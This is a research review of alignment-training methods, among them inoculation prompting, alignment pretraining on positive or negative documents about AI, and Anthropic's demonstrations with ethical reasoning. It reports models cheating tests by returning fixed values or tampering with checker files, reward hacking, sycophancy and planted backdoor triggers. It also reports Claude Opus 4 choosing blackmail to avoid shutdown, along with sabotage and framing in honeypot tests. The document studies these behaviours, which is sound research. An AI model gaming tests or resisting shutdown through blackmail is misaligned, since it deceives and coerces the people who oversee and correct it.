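Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that each taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. The first contained only programming solutions that cheated by returning a fixed value to pass the one test shown in the prompt. After training Qwen-2-7B on these solutions, the researchers checked its programs with two further tests. Two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better at programming than before training, probably because it had learned correct Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions.

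In the second dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, so Llama 3 8B would do badly if it relied on ambiance. The best inoculation prompt, which presented the misleading pattern as fact, restored most of the accuracy lost because of the pattern. A prompt can therefore partly substitute for balancing a dataset, but the developer still has to know about the spurious correlation.

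The third dataset taught Gemma 2B to check users' answers to arithmetic problems. Because those answers were always right, the model also learned to agree with wrong ones. Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced this habit when used during training, but prompts asking for praise reduced only how much the model praised users. Changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. The fourth dataset consisted of persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit. Training on it with four of the five inoculation prompts reduced abuse more than adding a safety instruction when the model was used.

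Instructions unrelated to the bad habit, such as an instruction to answer in English, worked much less well. This control matters because any added instruction makes the training prompts differ from the prompts the model receives in use. Tan and colleagues ran a stricter control with insecure code. A prompt that described a coding assistant whose code often had subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors did not.

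Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the bad habit before training. Measuring this takes much less compute than training a model with each candidate. The correlation between this measure and a prompt's later success was 0.57 for cheating in the model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with wrong answers, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews.

The rule failed for Qwen-2-7B. None of the prompts made the original model cheat, yet several worked well in training. A lower loss at the start of training is unlikely to explain this, unless the prompts raised the probability of cheating too slightly to show in the model's answers. The model may also have learned early in training to link the prompt to cheating, so that the prompt then accounted for the cheating in the remaining examples.

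Adding the prompts to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on any of the tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. A bigger concern is that two of the six models tested became more willing to misbehave when asked. Early experiments also suggested that longer training weakens the protection.

### Preventing emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, each time with the same prompt describing the assistant as malicious. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained examples of cheating, and the third contained only unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the prompt greatly reduced misalignment on general questions. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, the one trained on insecure code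 still wrote it. This fits the persona account, since the prompt accounts for the malice that the examples seem to imply without specifying any particular behaviour.

The method also worked against a planted trigger. In another dataset, the code was insecure only when the user's message contained a certain string, and a model trained on these data became misaligned whenever that string appeared. Telling the model in the inoculation prompt that the assistant was malicious when the message contained an unusual token was enough to prevent this. The developer did not need to know the string or which examples contained it.

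### Permitting cheating in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model itself produces the bad examples when it cheats to pass a faulty test and gets rewarded for it. This is called reward hacking, and it made Anthropic's models broadly misaligned.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried inoculation in the company's reinforcement learning in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in production training.

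A prompt that permits cheating may work the same way as a teacher's request for insecure code. An honest assistant might also cheat if the developers allowed it, so the cheating is no longer evidence of a deceptive character.

One such prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), describes known ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests can run, and asks the model to use them because this will help the developers find faulty tests. The study also tested fine-tuning on synthetic documents as a form of inoculation, but this did not prevent misalignment from reward hacking.

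In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models worked on arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the file that checked their answers. During training, the prompt included a sentence that hinted at the loophole, and the models cheated in nearly all cases. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost never cheated. The experiment measured only cheating, so it provides no evidence about broader misalignment.

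In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training examples, so there is also a risk that a request to cheat will lead it to try cheats it would not otherwise have found. Wichers and colleagues describe a variant that could avoid this, in which the model writes its responses without the request in the prompt and the developer adds the request only for the training step.

### Whether any fixed prompt would do

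Part of inoculation's apparent success in these tests may come from removing a familiar sentence, whatever that sentence requests. If the same sentence appears in every training prompt, the model may learn to show its new behaviour only when that sentence is present. This effect, known as conditionalisation, would weaken wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. Riché and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which traits came to depend on a fixed training prompt even when the prompt had nothing to do with them.

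The controls by Tan and Wichers partly answer this objection, since unrelated prompts worked much less well than relevant ones. Still, inoculation sometimes weakens wanted traits. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it use capitals less often. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, inoculating Llama 3.1 8B against a poetic style lowered its score for stating how confident it was from 83.4 to 67.9 out of 100. But inoculating Qwen2.5-7B against capitals raised its score for answering in French from 32.0 to 52.9, which a general weakening of all traits cannot explain.

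One way to separate the two effects is to reword the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that no single sentence marks the training examples. In the earlier experiments, this usually restored part of the wanted trait but often brought back much of the unwanted one too. So both effects probably occur, and their relative size seems to depend on the model and the data.

### When the unwanted trait returns

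Inoculation leaves the trait in the model. At best, the model learns to show the trait only on request, and other prompts may also trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that asked for malice. The copies seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but several harmless system prompts made them misaligned, including some that hardly resembled the inoculation prompt. The same system prompts did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

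They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the dataset based on Hitler's biography. Seven of ten copies then identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent without inoculation. But when the inoculation prompt was present, those seven copies did so in close to 100 per cent of cases. The rate was also substantial under some prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt or had the opposite meaning. With a different inoculation prompt that worked better, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to it.

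These experiments trained models on responses they had not written themselves, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. To get closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write obviously wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions. They discarded answers containing any word that began with "a", because a model trained on its own unfiltered output would have had almost nothing to learn.

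After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6 per cent of general questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's answers. It showed no misalignment under the two other prompts in the test when trained on its own answers. In a further test, training on its own answers reduced misalignment substantially in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Misalignment under such prompts was greater when the model was less likely to give the training answers itself, which supports the idea that surprising responses cause broader changes. Including the reasoning that led to each answer also reduced the misalignment, but did not eliminate it.

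A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of harmful advice, again under a prompt that asked for malice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt. For many other prompts, the researchers measured the similarity between the model's activations just before it answered and the average of those activations over the inoculated training examples.

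The model misbehaved more often when the activations were more similar, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Similarity of wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, gave correlations of only 0.67 and 0.51. For a second trait, writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations and slightly negative for text. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer of the model with the highest correlation, which may overstate how well their measure predicts behaviour, and they did not test whether the similarity causes the trait to return. Developers could still use the measure to find prompts worth testing before they release a model.

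### Adding clean examples under ordinary prompts

If every training example contains the request, none shows the model how to behave without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues address this with stratified inoculation, which needs a small set of clean examples that have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. These get varied ordinary prompts, some of which ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5 per cent of the available examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25 per cent of the training data.

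The table compares this with plain inoculation on the same 5 per cent of clean examples, and with ordinary training on clean data alone. Scores run from 0 to 100, and those for the unwanted trait are averages over six kinds of prompt that do not ask for it.

| Unwanted trait | Its score: plain inoculation | Its score: stratified | Its score: clean data only | Wanted trait: plain inoculation | Wanted trait: stratified |
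|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in every case and lowered the wanted trait only in the case of harmful financial advice. It also reduced emergent misalignment, from 28.5 to 12.6 per cent of answers for financial advice, from 29.3 to 10.6 for medical advice and from 11.0 to 2.1 for sports advice. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so part of the gain comes from the ordinary prompts.

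Mistaking a bad example for a clean one is worse than the reverse, because bad examples under ordinary prompts made the unwanted trait much more common, while clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when fairly sure that it is. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which examples were clean because they had written both versions of each response, and they did not test the method with a classifier on real data.

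Filtering the data down to the clean 5 per cent and repeating it about 20 times made the unwanted trait even rarer than stratified inoculation did. These models kept 91 per cent of the wanted trait, compared with 97 per cent for stratified inoculation. But the repetition badly damaged one of the six models. When it was trained on financial advice, 287 of its 600 answers were too garbled to score, compared with 2 after a single pass.

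A model trained with stratified inoculation still shows the unwanted trait when a prompt asks for it. Replacing some of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened the trait roughly in proportion to the number replaced. In another version, the training prompts asked for the trait only if a password was present, and clean examples showed good behaviour when the password was wrong or missing. This tied the trait much more closely to the correct password, which a company could delete from users' messages before they reach the model. The researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that might produce the trait without the password.

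### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Some traits are hard to request in a prompt because the model refuses, lacks the ability or does not follow instructions reliably. Riché and colleagues instead supply the trait with an inoculation adapter, which they train on examples of the unwanted trait alone. These examples can come from a different subject. They then freeze this adapter and train a second one on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less towards learning it. Finally, they discard the first adapter and use the model with only the second.

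In one test, the training answers were in French, with each letter shifted by a cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French without the cipher. Asking for the cipher in the prompt did not prevent the model from learning it, because the model could not use the cipher on request before training. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, although the training data contained no readable French words.

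The adapters also left fewer prompts that could bring the trait back. In three set-ups where plain inoculation left such prompts, the basic adapter method added none among those tested. An automated search for harmful behaviour also found no prompts that made these models significantly more misaligned than the original. Riché and colleagues consider the search only weak evidence, because it may have missed some prompts. The adapters probably help partly because the developer removes them before use, so a user's prompt cannot activate them.

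The method requires an extra training run, and the basic version preserves less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Two other versions learn when to weaken the inoculation adapter during training. They preserve more of the wanted trait but suppress the unwanted trait less, and the unwanted trait returns under more prompts. On average over nine set-ups, the adapters balanced preserving the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than inoculation prompting, but the results were too uncertain to show by how much.

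Riché and colleagues also tried adapters that did not contain the unwanted trait. A random adapter made little difference, but one trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Conditionalisation may therefore affect this method too, since a model can come to depend on an adapter present only in training, just as it can come to depend on a sentence in the prompt.

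## What a model reads about AI before fine-tuning

A model already has some idea of what an AI assistant is like before developers fine-tune it. Its pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers, news about chatbots and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. When post-training teaches the model to act as an AI, it may behave like the AI systems in that text, and so behave badly if most of them do. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in an essay in March 2025. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), inspired by Turner's essay and earlier ones by Janus and Joe Carlsmith, tests the idea by pretraining models on different amounts of text about AI.

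The idea fits the view that a model learns many characters in pretraining. When a prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the chance of a bad action is

p(bad action | AI) = Σ p(bad action | character) · p(character | AI)

where the sum is over all the characters that the model associates with AI. Suppose that 30 per cent of this association is with sinister machines, which take the bad action 80 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent is with helpful ones, which take it 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a bad action is then 31 per cent. If new text raises the share of helpful machines to 95 per cent, the chance falls to 13.5 per cent. It is harder to predict what happens if a developer removes all text about AI, because the model then has to base its idea of an AI on something else.

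### Models that differ in their text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared four main models with 6.9 billion weights. All four had 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining, but their text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model had whatever the web text happened to contain about AI.
- The filtered model had almost no text about AI.
- The third model had the unfiltered text and added documents about AI systems that behave badly.
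- The fourth had the unfiltered text and added documents about AI systems that behave well.

The blocklist filter removed every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "kills". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including a lot of neutral text, such as a news report on a public discussion of military ethics. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed the filter.

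To score the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on well-known texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The bad one would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other aim of its own. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the goals its developers want or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, including both orders of the answers, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time.

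For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news stories, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faces a similar situation. The AI takes the good action in one set and the bad action in the other, and each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The full collection has almost 15 million documents, which would cost an estimated $4,000 to $8,000 to generate. Each of the two models trained with added documents received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, or 1 per cent of its training data. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

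The researchers also trained versions that read the added documents only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Half of those tokens came from the added documents and half from ordinary midtraining data. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before and after post-training. The figures after post-training come from tests with a system prompt that tells the model it is an AI assistant.

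| Text about AI | Before: article questions | Before: textbook questions | After: article questions | After: textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Negative documents at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
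| Positive documents at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |
| Filtered, with positive documents throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |

Before post-training, positive documents reduced the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and the effect was just as clear on the textbook questions. The evidence that negative documents do harm is more mixed. When they were included throughout training, they raised the rate only to 51 per cent, which is about chance, and made no difference on the textbook questions. When they were added at the end of training, the rate rose to 74 per cent, well above chance.

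### Removing negative text and adding positive text

Filtering lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points on the article questions, while adding positive documents lowered it by 36. Doing both worked slightly better than only adding documents, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after post-training. Tice and colleagues therefore conclude that filtering on this scale isn't worth the effort and the loss of useful text.

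The researchers think the positive documents worked better because many describe an AI that considers the bad action and then decides against it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations, so its choices depended on a prior formed from other text. When it took a personality test as an AI, its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, which suggests it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

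The comparison gives adding text an advantage over filtering, however. The researchers wrote the positive documents with the test situations in mind, whereas the filter removed text about AI in general, including neutral and favourable accounts. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of removing negative text.

Positive text also worked much less well when it did not cover the kinds of situation in the test. In one variant, the researchers used 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. In another, they used stories about a virtuous being known only by a newly invented token, and then told the model that it was this being. Both did far worse than the documents based on the questions. Many of the words in stories describe plot and scenery, so the models may have read less about how an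 AI behaves. The other likely reason is that the stories were less similar to the test.

### What remained after post-training

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3 but without reinforcement learning. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, each used twice, followed by preference training. Post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained with positive documents from 36 to 29 points, so most of the effect remained.

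After post-training, the model that had read negative documents throughout training made bad choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the unfiltered model. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, though the result resembles the earlier finding that some toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to correct later. They trained each model only once, so they could not check whether the result would recur.

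The published models Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B chose the bad action on 13 and 14 per cent of the article questions under the same system prompt, about as often as the model trained with positive documents. They are much more capable than the models in the study, and their developers had not added these documents. Ordinary training can evidently reach the same score, and the study does not show whether positive documents would improve such a model further.

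Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems to test whether they would revert to how they behaved before post-training. The models generally kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. The researchers had first reported that the unfiltered model and the one with negative documents did revert, after a shorter run of about 120 million tokens. Whether the effects of post-training last may therefore depend on the details of the data and training.

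Positive documents slightly reduced general ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49 per cent in the unfiltered model to 45 with positive documents throughout and 47 with positive documents at the end. Negative documents throughout lowered it to 46, so the content of the positive documents is probably not the cause. With one run per model, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

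The positive documents had made good answers more likely, but they did not protect against emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on positive documents recommended that a world ruler impose "absolute censorship".

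### Test format, similarity and timing

Choosing between two written actions is a weak test of what a model would do, because the good option is often easy to recognise and the model does not have to carry it out. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say that more realistic tests need long reasoning and tool use, which their models could not manage. They had used their computing budget for several small models instead of one large one, because they could only see the effect of the text about AI by comparing models.

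A related problem is that the test resembles the documents. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but the same language model wrote them in the same format about many of the same risks. The good results on these questions rule out memorised answers, but the model may have learned only a narrow lesson, such as "in stories about AI safety, the AI picks the cautious option".

It is also unclear whether the documents have to come before post-training. The effect may survive because of what the documents contain, not because the model read them early. The late versions give this some support, since half a billion tokens at the end worked almost as well after post-training as eleven times as many spread throughout. This is convenient for developers, who can add the documents to an existing model. To find out whether early placement has any benefit of its own, researchers would also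 need to test a model that reads the same documents only after post-training.

The models were also small, and their post-training did not include the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project expects this difference to matter. The group, whose scenario *AI 2027* was a source for some of the test questions, cites a forecast that reasoning training would grow from 1 to 10 per cent of computing to half by 2026. It argues that post-training will therefore shape a model's values more, and that characters from pretraining text will shape them less. It concedes that it knows of no formal argument connecting a share of computing to a share of values. The argument can still be tested, because it implies that the effect of the documents should fade as reinforcement learning increases.

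### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported such a test on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, because that might have hidden the documents' effect.

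On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the positive copy did best of the three and the negative copy did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the good action much more often than the original models.

The order did not hold in more realistic tests. Seven were chat tests of behaviour such as deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, blackmail, and compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models. The positive and negative copies scored similarly on five of the seven, while the positive copy did better on blackmail and the negative copy did better on concern for people's long-term welfare. In tests where the model acted as an agent, for instance on programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

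In the chat tests, both the positive and the negative copy did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that text about misalignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the text behaves, and that this might make good behaviour easier to learn in reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not control for the possibility that the documents also made the models better at recognising when they were being tested.

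These results are the best available evidence on whether the multiple-choice scores predict behaviour, and they suggest that the scores predict it poorly. It is still unclear whether positive text can work in large models, because OpenAI used only a fairly small amount of text from one collection of documents and added it late. Safety training might also have strengthened the text's effect.

### A few examples against millions of words

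OpenAI's test did not show why the effect faded. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied similar training in an invented world, where nothing the models had read about real AI systems could interfere. Each model had to choose a crew for a trading voyage. Some models read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights. The main comparison used 190 million tokens of midtraining.

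The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In test cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit model chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The fine-tuning examples fitted both rules equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the documents decided the outcome. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they have read different documents beforehand.

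A small number of examples was enough to outweigh the prior that the documents had set. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones on which the rules disagreed and that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The result was similar across model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

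Asking the model about its values in chat would not have revealed the change, because the charter model with the 2 per cent of conflicting examples still knew the rules and endorsed them about as often as the one without. It had also become more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as following it became more expensive.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach behaviour that fine-tuning never demonstrates, which is much of the reason for using them. The fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, and the models learned those five perfectly even without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules but contained no examples of anyone following them.

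Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a version of Gemma 4, the documents increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the more profitable crew.

The experiments concern trade rules, and the researchers note that leading companies may use better methods than the published ones. But the experiments suggest a plausible explanation for OpenAI's result. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may include many cases where cheating or cutting corners is rewarded, and even a small share of such cases could affect the model more than a large number of stories about honest machines.

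Geodesic Research, which ran the *Alignment Pretraining* study, acknowledges that the method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that replications have found models getting worse during reinforcement learning. The group has moved from full pretraining to midtraining, mostly on an open model with 120 billion weights. It plans to test how well different documents prepare a model for reinforcement learning on agent tasks. It also reports that leading developers already use related methods, including Anthropic, which trains on stories and documents about Claude's constitution.

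### If a model knows too little about AI failures

Some people have proposed keeping discussions of AI risk out of training data, or even not publishing them. Filtering had a modest benefit in the experiments, but either measure could leave a model unable to judge its own situation. If a faulty test rewards cheating, a model that has read about reward hacking may recognise a known flaw in training. A model that hasn't has less context for what it did, and may learn something broader and worse from the reward. Inoculation prompting depends on the same kind of context.

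A model without this knowledge would also be less useful for alignment research and a poor adviser on the risks of AI. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the newer *Alignment Pretraining*, says that the newer study did not make filtering a central recommendation because positive documents helped far more. Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrow filters, for example to remove detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when nobody is watching.

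Even perfect control over what a model reads about AI would address only one cause of misalignment. A capable agent might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, even if it had never read about an AI doing so. O'Brien thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk. His team has been working on documents that explain away bad behaviour during training, much as an inoculation prompt does, so that later rewards for such behaviour are less likely to bring out a misaligned persona. He describes the first results as modestly positive and says the method is not yet ready for production.

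## Demonstrations of good behaviour and the reasons given with them

Developers can teach a model good behaviour by training it on examples, but those examples fit more than one rule. If an AI agent in an example finds compromising emails and leaves them alone, the model may learn to respect people's privacy, or only to leave emails alone. If the agent also explains its choice, the example fits fewer rules. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained Anthropic's Claude models on demonstrations with and without reasons and compared the results. They also trained the models on documents about the principles behind good behaviour.

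### Blackmail tests and the gap in Claude 4's training

The researchers wanted to reduce agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions on its own initiative to reach a goal. Their three main tests are honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical. One is the blackmail scenario that Google DeepMind later adapted for Gemini. In it, the model has the goal of serving American interests and discovers that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The other two give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials.

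They considered three possible causes. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or training on other tasks might have encouraged it. The third possibility was the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety data, which would have left such behaviour to the model's prior. They think this gap is largely responsible, and several results support them:

- In a small-scale rerun of post-training that focused on safety data, the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off early.
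- Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have shaped a character called Claude more than its idea of AI agents in general.
- Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced misalignment. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and the fine-tuning that followed was the same as without them.

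The falling rate in the rerun is evidence against the first cause, because training that rewarded misbehaviour should have raised the rate. The second cause is harder to rule out, because the rerun focused on safety data and so provides little evidence about how training on programming or mathematics affects the model. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI, reinforcement learning on such tasks improved the scores on every chat test except blackmail. The success of the stories does not prove there was a gap either, because they might reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

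### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers then sampled the model's own responses and kept about 10,000 (roughly 30 million tokens) in which it did not take the unethical option. Training Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average misalignment in the three tests from 22 to only 15 per cent, even though every example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

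The researchers then sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, which they removed before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only responses that resisted the temptation, but these discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the earlier ones. In one response, an AI facing an unfair performance measure reasons that changing the data would be falsification, and decides to argue against the measure openly.

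Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 per cent. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

A short calculation suggests why the first dataset taught the model so little. If a model resists temptation with probability P, and the developer keeps only the responses in which it does so, these differ from its usual responses by an average of

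−ln P

nats each. With P = 0.78, as in the tests before training, this is only 0.25 nats for a whole transcript of about 3,000 tokens. The model was already writing most of these responses by itself. Responses sampled under extra instructions are less like its own, so they can change it more, and some of the improvement may come from this difference alone. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would also have needed responses sampled under instructions unrelated to ethics, and they report no such control.

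This explanation also fits another variant, in which the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training. This reduced misalignment further. It is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the ruthless prompt makes a good response less likely before training, so training has to change the model more.

Harmful behaviour can also depend on more than the actions in the data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B leaked information more often after training on artificial records of harmful tool use. Filtering the harmful actions out of the records did not meaningfully lower the rate. Blackmail stayed below 3 per cent in every version of the model, so the effect was limited to certain situations.

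### Advice to people in ethical dilemmas

In the dataset that worked best for its size, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The model's response follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should think, behave and weigh different goals.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence system should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, because the choice requires knowledge of the grid and should involve the people responsible for it. It then suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the system more authority.

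The researchers produced these conversations in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude improve the prompt, for example by making it sound more like a real person.
5. Sample a response under a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
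6. Have Claude review the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to follow it as closely as possible.

The table compares the datasets by their effect on Sonnet 4:

| Added training data | Tokens | Average misalignment in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
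| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios close to the tests. It also changed what the model did when it had to act itself. In one blackmail trial, the trained model listed its options and rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy. It then accepted the shutdown as a legitimate company decision.

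Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2 per cent, a rise that may be due to chance. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no added data. Conversations about dilemmas therefore barely lowered the rate until Claude had rewritten the responses, even though the prompt for the first drafts already encouraged it to follow the constitution. As in the Gemini experiments on replacing a teacher's responses, changing the answers to the same prompts had a large effect. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the ablation does not show how much the reasons contributed.

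### Documents and stories about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution directly, through synthetic documents. Claude first listed a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents of each subtype, and a separate copy of Claude revised them. A final filter removed any inconsistent with the constitution. The instructions allowed documents that criticised the constitution, but not ones in which Claude broke it.

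Training on a collection of more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 per cent. A version with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rates are higher than in the table because they cover only the blackmail test and come from models with little other post-training. The rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Reducing this one behaviour took far more text with the documents than with the advice, and the models still blackmailed at a substantial rate.

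The stories could describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many modelled good mental health through characters who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many described only ordinary conversations with users. The researchers do not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work. Generic stories about kind AIs had worked poorly in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

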